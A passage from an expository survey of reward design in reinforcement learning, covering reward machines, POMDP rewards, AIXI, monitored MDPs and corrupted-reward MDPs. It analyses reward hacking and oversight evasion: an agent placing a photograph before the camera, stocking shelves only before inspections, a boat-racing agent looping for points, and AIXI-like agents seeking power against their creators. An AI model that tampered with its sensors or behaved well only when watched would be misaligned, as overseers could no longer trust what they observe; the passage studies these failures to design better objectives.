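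Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, a transition machine, which predicts the next observation. The agent chooses actions based on the observation and the states of both machines. Their algorithm starts with a tree of all the recorded event sequences and merges branches whose predictions never conflict. It took 1.3 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid, compared with 5.3 and 104 seconds for two earlier methods. On a 4-by-4 grid it took 3.9 seconds, compared with about 5,500 and over 6,000. On a 5-by-5 grid it took 56.1 seconds, and both earlier methods ran out of time. A Q-learning agent that used the learned machines reached the optimal policy on a 25-by-25 grid. The method assumes a deterministic environment. In a random environment, the agent may need a probability distribution over hidden states (a belief) instead.

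### When a network benefits from the machine's state

A recurrent network can in principle develop this memory on its own, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the memory update together with the policy to maximise reward. It reports better results than methods that train the memory to make predictions. The choice of network can matter a lot. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) compares three networks on a task that requires some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Mamba averaged a reward of 7.37, though with a wide spread, while a Transformer averaged 0.17 and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, averaged 0.20. On tasks that a finite-state machine can express, the three had similar rewards.

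*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests when a network discovers the state of a hidden automaton from reward alone. At each step of an episode, the agent chooses the next symbol in a string with probability one half; otherwise the symbol is chosen at random. The agent sees every symbol and earns 1 at the end if the automaton accepts the string. In one set of tasks, the automaton accepts binary numbers divisible by k. Allchin compared a recurrent network trained only on reward with one that also had to predict the automaton's true state during training. The second network never received the state as input, so it still had to track the state itself when acting. The table gives success as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over five runs.

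| k | Success with reward alone | Change from the state target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

Tasks with the same number of states can differ in difficulty. Divisibility by 2 takes two states and depends only on the last digit, so the network doesn't need to store the earlier ones. A task that requires an even number of 1s also has two states, but it is harder because every digit matters. Each symbol either swaps the two states or leaves them unchanged, so two strings that lead to different states still do so after the same symbols are added to both. Allchin calls automata with this property permutation automata. A single random digit late in the string makes an even and an odd count equally likely, which hides the effect of an early choice on the final reward.

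Allchin then tested 153 randomly generated automata. The network failed to learn the state for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. A network of the same kind could learn it when trained directly on the correct states. All seven automata Allchin extracted from real process logs, such as loan applications and billing, were learnable, while two based on checksum and divisibility rules were hard. A state target is therefore most likely to help with running counts and checksums, and less likely to help with workflows in which the agent reaches a stage and stays there.

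In some tasks, adding the reward machine's state to the agent's input doesn't help the agent. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, use a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe. But the only reward is 1 at the goal, which a reward machine can reproduce with a single state. Because that state never changes, it contains no information the agent can use.

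With the original reward, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised RetNet's success rate from 16% to 75% and an LSTM's from 14% to 26%. When the added reward was for returning to known cells, all five networks succeeded in only 2% to 7% of episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that it matters which behavior a frequent reward is given for. The comparison is not exact, because each reward for returning to a known cell was only 1/128 as large as each reward for progress.

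### Changing how rewards are combined

An owner might judge a month by its best day, its worst day or its average. In that case the daily rewards can stay the same while the rule for combining them changes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, point out that many such rules can process one reward at a time, as the discounted sum does. If R is the result for all later rewards, the sum is r + γR and the discounted maximum is max(r, γR). Some rules need more than one number. The mean needs a count and a total, and the range needs the highest and lowest rewards. In a deterministic environment, replacing the sum with a maximum gives a new Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

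v(s) = max[r(s,a), γv(s')].

This recursion works backwards from the end of the episode, summarising the future, but state augmentation can produce the same total by working forwards and summarising the past. Suppose there is no discounting and the rewards are 2, 5 and 3. The agent stores the highest reward so far, starting at 0, and at each step receives the increase in that number. The new rewards are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 5. For the mean, the agent stores the number of rewards and their sum, and the new rewards are 2, 1.5 and about −0.17, which add up to the mean, 3.33. This is the history-dependent reward from Bowling and colleagues' argument, where the reward at each step is the change in utility.

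Tang and colleagues' method keeps the original state, which avoids enlarging the problem but can leave out information that matters for a decision. Suppose the owner cares only about the best day, and the manager can choose between earning 4 for certain and a coin toss for 0 or 6. If no earlier day earned anything, the certain option is better, with a maximum of 4 compared with an average maximum of 3 for the coin toss. If an earlier day earned 5, the coin toss is better, because it raises the average maximum to 5.5 while the certain option leaves the maximum at 5. A policy based on stock alone can't make the right choice in both cases.

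When rewards are combined by taking their mean, past rewards can change which future is best, even if nothing is random. One day with a reward of 3 has a higher mean than three days with a reward of 2.5 each. But after a first day with a reward of 0, the overall means are 1.5 and 1.875, so the three days are better. A designer who changes the combining rule should check whether past rewards can have this effect, because if they can, the policy needs the running statistic.

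### Signs of too little memory and too much

When the same transition sometimes earns different rewards, logged data can help show whether the state is missing some history or the reward is just noisy. The designer can split the records by earlier events, such as whether the robot had already visited the coffee machine. If the split explains the difference, the state should record that event. An agent with too little memory may also show it in its behaviour, by moving back and forth between two places, skipping a required step or, like the corridor robot, doing worse when it stops exploring.

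An agent can perform poorly for reasons other than missing memory. On one of Allchin's tasks, where the string must end in 1000, the agent reached only 41% of the best possible success, even though a simple classifier could recover much of the automaton's state from its network. The agent needed better control more than it needed another variable.

Extra memory multiplies the number of situations in which the agent must learn how to act. If the office robot had to visit 10 places in any order, it would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory values to record which ones it had visited, and the 108 cells would become 110,592 pairs of cell and memory value. Learned machines can also grow far larger than the task requires. On the 25-by-25 grid, Wu and colleagues' full method found a reward machine with 2 states. When they withheld the transition machine's state from the reward learner, the learned reward machine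 had 218 states with 1,000 episodes of data and 15 with 10,000. Because the number of states fell so much with more data, most of the 218 were probably fitting the sample rather than the task.

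## Rewards when the state is hidden

The office robot could always work out its reward from what it had seen, because it knew its position and could remember picking up the coffee. A warehouse manager whose stock is sometimes stolen at night can't always tell how much is left. The records may show 2 items when the shelf holds only 1, and remembering more of the past doesn't reveal the true number. Profit still depends on the true stock, so the owner has to decide whether the reward should depend on that stock, on what the manager observes or on what the manager believes.

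The usual model for such problems is the partially observable MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as an MDP plus a set of observations and a probability O(o|s',a) of observing o after action a has led to state s'. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s). After each action and observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

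b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ_s P(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a),

where P(o|b,a) is the overall probability of the observation and makes the new beliefs add up to 1. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The agent can therefore treat the belief as its state and plan in an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

### Three places to put the reward

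In the table, o is the observation that follows action a.

| Reward depends on | Reward function | Expected reward under belief b |
|---|---|---|
| the hidden state | r(s,a) | Σ_s b(s) r(s,a) |
| the observation | r(o,a) | Σ_o P(o\|b,a) r(o,a) |
| the belief | ρ(b,a) | ρ(b,a) |

When reward depends on the hidden state, the agent can calculate its expected reward by averaging over the possible states, weighted by its belief in each. This may seem to reward the agent "for merely believing that it is in good states", but Kaelbling and colleagues explain that with a correct model, the beliefs match the true probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward. An agent without a model must learn one before it can plan. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which uses a reward r(s,a,s'), the agent must estimate the transitions, the observation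 probabilities, the starting states and the reward.

A reward on observations is easier to learn from than one on hidden states, because the agent can compute it from what it sees. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020), Jin, Kakade and colleagues assume a known reward r(o) on the grounds that agents can observe their rewards in most applications. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) makes the same assumption.

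Any observation reward can be converted into a state reward with the same expected return by averaging over what the agent might observe:

r(s,a) = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Σ_o O(o|s',a) r(o,a).

The reverse conversion can fail. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) studies models that replace the hidden state with the probabilities of future observations. In one example, an agent in a five-cell corridor earns 1 for picking up a load at one end when it isn't already carrying one, and 1 for dropping the load at the other end. It can distinguish the two ends from the cells between them, but it can't see whether it is carrying a load. Carrying a load doesn't affect any future observation, so no reward built from predicted observations can depend on it. The closest approximation gives 0.5 at either end, whether or not the agent is loaded, and the best policy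 for that reward is to go to one end and stay there.

Baisero and Amato ran this policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Its average return was 9.1 under the approximate reward but 0.6 under the real one, compared with 1.2 for random moves and 4.5 for the best policy. They also found that 8 of 63 standard test problems had rewards that this kind of model could not represent exactly. They solve this by adding predictions of future rewards to the predictions of future observations. In the corridor, a reward machine that records which end the agent visited last would also work.

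### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate rewards that depend on the state with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, -100 for opening the door with the tiger, and -1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger equally likely to be behind either one.

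Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief becomes 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected payoff rises to about 6.7.

| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
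|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An agent that acted on the most likely state would open a door after the first sound and lose 6.5 on average. If the agent has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening when 10p − 100(1 − p) > −1, or p > 0.9, where p is the agent's belief that the prize is behind that door.

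The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, so this takes 2/0.745, or about 2.7, sounds on average. After subtracting the penalties for listening, the agent gains an average of about 4 for each door it opens. The reward function has no term for information, so listening is worthwhile only because it improves the later choice of door.

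If the sounds are right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen until it has heard five more sounds from one side than from the other. That takes about 15 sounds on average, and the expected reward from opening a door is then only 5.2. The agent now loses about 10 per door, but it cannot leave the game, and it would lose about 16 if it listened for the same number of steps without opening a door.

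### Rewards for finding something out

Sometimes the designer wants the agent only to gather information that someone else will use. For example, a surveillance system may have to locate an intruder while human operators decide how to respond. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, argue that a reward on states and actions can't express such a goal directly. In the tiger problem, the designer would want a high reward when the agent's probability that the tiger is behind the left door is close to 0 or 1, and a low reward when it is 0.5. But the expected reward Σ_s b(s) r(s,a) is linear in the belief b, so if it equals 1 when that probability is 0 and when it is 1, it also equals 1 at 0.5.

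They therefore define the reward on the belief itself. One example is based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. With two doors, ρ is 0 at a belief of 0.5, about 0.39 after one sound and about 0.80 after two that agree. The agent can also earn this reward without seeing what it is looking for. If it has searched every room but one, it knows where the hidden object is.

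Many POMDP planners rely on the value function being convex, which means that the value at the average of two beliefs is never above the average of their values. Araya-López and colleagues prove that a convex ρ keeps the value function convex, so these planners need only small changes. The planners work with flat pieces, so they approximate the curved entropy reward by the highest of several tangents. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) uses the same approximation.

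Later methods relax these conditions. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) presents a method that plans by simulation and accepts any reward ρ(b,a,b'), where b' is the next belief. This includes rewards for learning as little as possible, which a designer might want to use to protect someone's privacy. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) extends planning to continuous spaces. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) treats expected free energy, the quantity agents minimise in the theory of active inference, as another utility that depends on the belief.

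Araya-López and colleagues discuss the objection that information is always a means to some other end, so a well-defined problem should have a state reward. They reply that designers sometimes choose to separate gathering information from using it, for example when nobody knows in advance what a search will find. That is a good reason to use a belief reward, but it can favour useless behaviour. An agent that receives only the entropy reward in the tiger problem would never open a door, because opening one returns the belief to 0.5. A warehouse manager rewarded in the same way for knowing the stock would do best never to order again, because the stock level is certain once the shelves are empty.

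One remedy is to combine the two kinds of reward. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes

ρ(b,a) = R(b) + α Σ_s b(s) r(s,a),

where R(b) rewards information and α sets the weight of the state reward. If there is a definite question to answer, the designer can often keep an ordinary state reward by making the answer an action. Suppose the agent earns 1 for naming the tiger's side correctly. Its expected reward is then 0.5 before it listens, 0.85 after one sound and 0.97 after two that agree. This reward also increases with certainty, and the designer can check it against the facts. Not every belief reward has such a counterpart. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that some MDPs defined on beliefs don't yield the best policy for any POMDP.

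### What a received reward reveals

A reward that depends on the hidden state is evidence about that state. In the warehouse, for any given order, every transition has a different reward. If the manager orders nothing and receives 7, the day must have started with 1 item and ended with none. If the reward is 6, the day started with 2 and ended with 1. A manager who receives the true profit each evening therefore knows the closing stock, however unreliable the records are, and is uncertain only about theft during the coming night.

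To use this evidence, the agent includes the reward in its belief update. With the four-argument function p(s',r|s,a) from Sutton and Barto's definition of an MDP, the update becomes

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ_s b(s) p(s',r|s,a),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula assumes that, once the action and next state are known, the reward says nothing more about the observation. It also needs the probabilities of the rewards the agent actually receives. A program that stores only the averages for ordering nothing, 5 at stock 1 and 6 at stock 2, would find that a reward of 7 matches neither.

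Published models differ on whether the agent may use rewards as evidence about the hidden state. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* argues for including them in the belief update. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), the agent receives r(s,a) but computes its belief from a history of only actions and observations. Baisero and Amato object to including rewards in the history. They see reward as a way to rank behaviour that may be available in training but not once the agent is in use. An agent that saw its rewards could use them to identify hidden states in a way that the standard POMDP doesn't allow.

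A problem in which the agent sees its reward can have a different best policy from one in which it doesn't. Suppose the tiger always stayed behind the same door. An agent that saw its reward would know where the tiger was after opening one door, and could earn 10 on every later step. An agent that didn't see its reward would, after two agreeing sounds and one opened door, still have a belief of 0.97 about where the tiger was, so the next opening would earn 6.7 on average.

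The model should therefore specify whether the agent sees the reward, both during training and in use. This doesn't matter if the reward is a known function of the observation, as in Jin and colleagues' model, because seeing the reward then adds no information.

### Rewards in models without states

A POMDP still requires someone to list the possible hidden states. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced in 2000, doesn't need this list. At each step it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t = (o_t, r_t), made up of an observation and a reward. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the whole history and the latest action. The history need not repeat or reduce to a small state. Because the history includes past rewards, the agent also uses them as evidence about its environment.

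AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program can describe. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the classical version, in which each environment ν starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. The agent multiplies each weight by the probability that ν assigns to the percepts so far, then chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture.

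Suppose two environments need programs of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter program starts with 4 times the weight. If it gives probability 0.5 to each of the next three percepts and the longer program predicts them all with certainty, the ratio falls to 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the longer program has twice the weight. The reward rule is part of each program, so the agent learns what earns reward the same way it learns how the world works. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, the agent also explores without a special bonus, because reducing its uncertainty leads to higher rewards later.

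No computer can run AIXI exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI's performance depends on its initial weights, and that a bad choice of weights can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally. A history-based model is mainly useful to a designer for examining assumptions that a list of states would hide.

One such assumption concerns what happens when the interaction stops. Some of AIXI's candidate programs stop producing percepts, and theorists often interpret this as a chance of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the environment has a one-half chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … =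 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

If we now subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns −1. The values become −2 and −1/3, and the agent prefers the action that may end the process, because everything after the end counts as 0, which is better than any negative reward. In a process that never ends, subtracting a constant would lower every policy's value equally.

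Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole history. The designer then has to choose a utility for histories that end early, instead of setting it to 0 by default. They also study treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next instead of as death, and see no strong reason to think the death interpretation is right.

### When actions can change the sensors

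So far the agent's actions have changed only the world and what the agent learns about it. Suppose the warehouse owner wants a stocked shelf and watches it through a camera that shows its true condition 90% of the time. The manager can keep the shelf stocked at a cost of 0.4 a day, or put a photograph of a full shelf in front of the camera for free. The owner can define the reward as 1 for each day the camera shows a full shelf, or as 1 for each day the shelf is full. The shelf starts empty, and γ is 0.95.

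| Policy | Return with the observation reward | Return with the state reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the shelf stocked | 10 | 12 |
| Use the photograph and never order | 20 | 0 |

The observation reward makes the photograph the better choice, although the shelf stays empty. The owner could use the action in r(o,a) to penalise the photograph, but this works only for tricks the owner has thought of. With the state reward, the photograph is worthless to a manager who plans with a correct model. Such a model predicts an image of a full shelf whatever the shelf contains, so seeing that image doesn't change the manager's belief about the shelf.

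More generally, an agent can't expect to raise its own belief in a good state by choosing what it will see. Averaged over the possible observations, the new belief always equals the prediction made before observing:

Σ_o P(o|b,a) b'(s') = Σ_s P(s'|s,a) b(s).

A state reward averaged over the belief therefore gives the agent no direct gain from interfering with its sensors. The agent can gain only by changing the world or by getting information that improves later decisions.

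This protection depends on the model. Suppose the belief program's model leaves out the photograph, so the program still treats each image as 90% reliable evidence. If the belief that the shelf is full starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.9 after one image and about 0.99 after two, assuming the manager doesn't change the stock. A planner using this model would not predict the rise, so it would have no reason to put up the photograph. But a program such as Q-learning that received the average Σ_s b(s) r(s,a) as its reward could learn to put it up by trial and error. An observation reward needs no model, so it avoids errors caused by a wrong one and can be the better choice when the agent can't change its sensors.

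AIXI is exposed to the same problem because it maximises the reward in its percepts. Of the programs it uses to model its environment, one might give a reward for items on the shelf and another for images of items. The two predict the same rewards as long as the images are accurate. Once the agent tries the photograph and receives a reward, the second program gains weight. The agent then has a reason to keep the photograph up, because its objective treats rewards for images the same as rewards for items.

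Wyeth and Hutter argue more broadly that an agent like AIXI would seek power to get higher returns, even at its creators' expense, whatever form its reward took. They therefore want agents whose utility functions people can specify directly.

Giving up the external reward signal doesn't solve the camera problem by itself. A history consists of actions and percepts, so a utility that counts images of full shelves still favours the photograph. But a utility on histories could ignore any image recorded after the manager covered the camera. The belief average is also a function of the history, because the history determines the belief. The important difference is whether the function gives credit for the images themselves or uses them as evidence about the shelf.

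### Whose observations define the goal

Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction between subjective and objective goals. A subjective goal concerns the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can compute the reward from its latest experience. An objective goal concerns the observations of a designer, who may see more than the agent does and may also see the agent's actions. The designer then sends the reward to the agent as an additional signal. Their theorem about Markov rewards holds in both cases, with the axioms applied to the designer's histories when the goal is objective.

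In the camera example, a goal about the images is subjective if the manager sees the same images as the owner. An owner who also visits the warehouse sees more than the images. Suppose the owner inspects the shelf on one day in ten, at random, and subtracts a penalty F if there is a photograph in front of the camera. Stocking the shelf earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 a day, and using the photograph earns an average of 1 − 0.1F, so stocking is better if the penalty is above 5. This works even if the manager doesn't see the inspection, as long as the manager receives the penalty.

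An objective goal in this sense is still a goal about observations, so it protects the owner only where the owner can observe what is happening. If the owner checked only the camera, the photograph would satisfy the owner's goal too. If the manager learned when inspections took place, the best policy might be to take down the photograph and stock the shelf just before each visit.

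## When the agent does not see its true reward

The owner's inspections work only because the manager sees the penalties. If the owner recorded the penalties privately, they would still count against the manager, but the manager couldn't learn from them. The standard model can't describe this case because it uses the same number for the reward that counts towards the agent's return, the signal the agent receives and what the designer wants.

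The true reward and the signal the agent receives can differ in several ways. A cleaning robot rewarded by its owner receives no signal while the owner is out, though its work is still good or bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that standing there gives it the maximum signal. The paper also cites a real agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. It received exactly the points the game awarded, but its designers wanted it to win.

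Monitored MDPs model missing reward signals, while corrupted-reward MDPs model wrong ones, including those caused by a badly chosen reward function.

### Monitored MDPs

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a second process, the monitor, which controls what the agent sees of its reward. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees an environment state s_E and a monitor state s_M. It chooses an environment action a_E and a monitor action a_M.
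2. The environment produces a reward r_E, which depends only on s_E and a_E.
3. The monitor sends the agent a value that depends on r_E, s_M and a_M. This value is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".
4. The agent also receives a monitor reward r_M, which it always sees. This is often a cost.
5. Both states change. The next monitor state can depend on both current states and both actions.

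The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ_t γᵗ (r_E,t + r_M,t),

whether or not it sees r_E. A robot that spills water while the owner is out loses as much reward as one that spills it in front of the owner. Since the monitor has no effect on r_E, hiding a spill gains nothing.

The agent still sees the state, unlike in a POMDP, though a problem can have both hidden states and hidden rewards. The closest earlier model is active reinforcement learning, studied by Schulze and Evans (2018) and Krueger and colleagues (2020), in which the agent can see its reward at any step by taking a fixed penalty. In a monitored MDP, a request to see the reward can fail, or the agent may first have to walk to a button or wait for an expert.

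### When looking is worth the cost

Suppose the owner wants satisfied customers, and the manager can measure their satisfaction only with a survey that costs 0.2 a day. The current window display earns 0.6 a day. A new display would earn either 1 or 0 a day, with equal probability. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Keep the current display and never survey | 12 |
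| Try the new display with a survey on the first day, then keep the better one | 15.5 |
| The same, but survey every day | 11.7 |

The first day of the second policy is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. After that, the manager earns 1 or 0.6 a day with equal probability, which adds 0.95 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12) = 15.2. One survey would be worth buying at any price below 3.7. Further surveys add no information. Holding one every day would cost another 3.8 in total, which makes daily surveys worse than none.

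A manager who already knows which display is better therefore has no reason to run the survey, but a manager who doesn't know can't find the best policy without it. Whether the survey is worthwhile also depends on the time remaining. Without discounting, it leaves the manager worse off if the shop closes in two days (1.1 with the survey, 1.2 without) and better off if it closes in three (1.9 with, 1.8 without). If satisfaction varied from day to day, the manager would need several surveys to tell which display is better.

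### Why unseen rewards are not zeros

A programmer might replace ⊥ with 0. If the new display earns 1, the program then records 0.8 for using it with a survey and 0 for using it without one, so it pays for surveys forever. Negative rewards cause worse mistakes, because the program can record 0 instead by skipping the survey.

In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between states A, B and C and can ask to see its reward without penalty. Going from B to A earns −10 and coming back earns 2. Going from B to C earns 1 and coming back earns −1, for a total of 0, which is the best the agent can do. An agent that counts unseen rewards as 0 asks to see its reward only when moving from A to B. It therefore calculates that each round trip from B to A earns 2, when the true total is −8.

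Skipping the update whenever the reward is missing doesn't work either, because Q-learning then never learns the value of acting without a survey. It either keeps paying for surveys or relies on its initial estimate of that value.

Parisi and colleagues tested both methods on three versions of a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 1. The agent lost 0.2 on every step with monitoring, which let it see its rewards. Two versions had cells worth −10, and in one of these the agent had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off. Both methods failed in every one of 100 runs on all three versions. The agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. The agent that skipped updates chose monitoring at every step where it could, and it moved at random when the button was off.

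A third method succeeded in all three versions. It keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each pair (s_E, a_E), whatever the monitor was doing, and uses that average in every Q-learning update. With noisy rewards, it took up to twice as long as an agent that always saw them.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every joint state, if every environment reward is visible under some monitor condition, and if the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the real reward or ⊥. When rewards are random, the chance of seeing a reward must also not depend on its size. Suppose the new display earns 1 on half of all days and 0 on the rest, and unhappy customers never answer the survey. Every answer is truthful, but the rewards seen average 1 instead of 0.5, so the manager switches to a display that is worse than the old one.

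### Exploring when rewards can be missing

In a task with sparse rewards, most rewards are 0, but the agent still observes each one, whereas an unseen reward could have any value. Many exploration methods depend on observing rewards, even zeros, because they assume that untried actions are good and use the observed rewards to correct that assumption.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which optimistic exploration fails. The agent is in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are very valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees nothing that contradicts its assumption, so it does the same thing next time. Adding visible penalties for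 distance from the large coin doesn't help, because taking the small coin ends those penalties sooner.

Their solution separates exploration from reward. At step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has visited least often and counts those visits as N. If (log t) / N is above a threshold, it goes to that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. To learn how to reach each pair, it trains a separate value function with an artificial reward of 1 for getting there, which it always observes. Because log t grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring falls to zero, but the agent keeps visiting every pair. They prove that the policy converges to the best one under the same conditions as before.

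They tested the method on several small environments, each with rewards always visible and with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half the time, and another showed them only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs per setting, only this method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Optimism worked well when rewards were visible and transitions deterministic, but it failed even when rewards were just hidden at random. The new method needs a lot of memory. With 100 states and 4 actions, its 400 value functions contain 160,000 numbers.

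### Rewards that can never be seen

Exploration cannot reveal a reward that is never visible. Parisi and colleagues call a monitored MDP unsolvable when no single policy is best for every reward function that fits what the agent can see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) aims instead for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. If surveys never covered the new display and rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the manager would keep the old display. If the new one is worth 1, the manager would get 0.4 less reward a day by keeping the old one.

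The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are permanently hidden. If it assumes too early that unseen rewards have the lowest possible value, it may never find one that is merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries to see rewards it hasn't seen yet. In the others, it maximises return, adding a bonus for uncertainty about what it can measure and assigning the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen.

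Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of this cautious target at all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so it can be 20 times higher with a monitor that works 5% of the time than with one that always works. They also show that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler problem with a single state.

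In one test, some cells on the way to a treasure had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when monitoring worked only 5% of the time. The 2024 exploration method kept visiting them because its random initial estimates of their rewards never changed. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that starting that method with pessimistic estimates would fix this in the long run. The test also suits the new algorithm because the hidden rewards had the lowest possible value. On 48 benchmarks from the 2024 work, the new algorithm did better than the 2024 method on 43 and about equally well on the other 5. In the test where monitoring worked 5% of the time, giving the new algorithm a correct model of the monitor reduced learning time by about 30%.

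An agent can sometimes do better by generalising from similar situations than by assuming the worst about rewards it cannot see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained neural networks to water plants in a 10-by-10 room where only the left half was monitored. The agent learned to water plants correctly in both halves, although the problem is formally unsolvable. But when cacti grew only in the unmonitored half, the agent watered them about as often as ordinary plants, and it never saw the penalty of 1 it received each time.

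To make the agent more careful, they trained 500 reward models on data from the monitored half and optimised the policy against the worst of every 10 sampled models. The agent then watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often, and ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often. The monitored half contained cacti this time, so the agent had already learned that watering some plants is harmful. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would have saved the cacti in the earlier experiment.

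### Corrupted-reward MDPs

A truthful monitor may leave out a reward but never changes it. Everitt and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent always receives a number that may be wrong. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, and the agent receives

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)).

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing in a state with a working sensor. The agent gets the same wrong number every time it returns to the shower, so averaging can't remove the error as it could with ordinary noise. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment.

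If nothing limits how the reward signal can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in another, and the signal is either correct or exactly reversed. A robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the first room earns a true reward of f per step if the signal is correct and 1 − f if it is reversed. Its worst-case regret per step is the larger of f and 1 − f, which is at least one half and at most 1.

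The general proof uses the same idea. It pairs each environment with another whose true reward is 1 − r(s) instead of r(s), and whose corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true returns over t steps in the two environments add up to t. So any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that the designer can guarantee correct signals in some states and that at most q of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats the signal as evidence about the true reward can do as badly as one that maximises the signal. In environments they construct with n risky states, both can have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step. The agent learns about each state only while in it, so if a corrupt state appears to be the best, observations from other states can't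 reveal the corruption.

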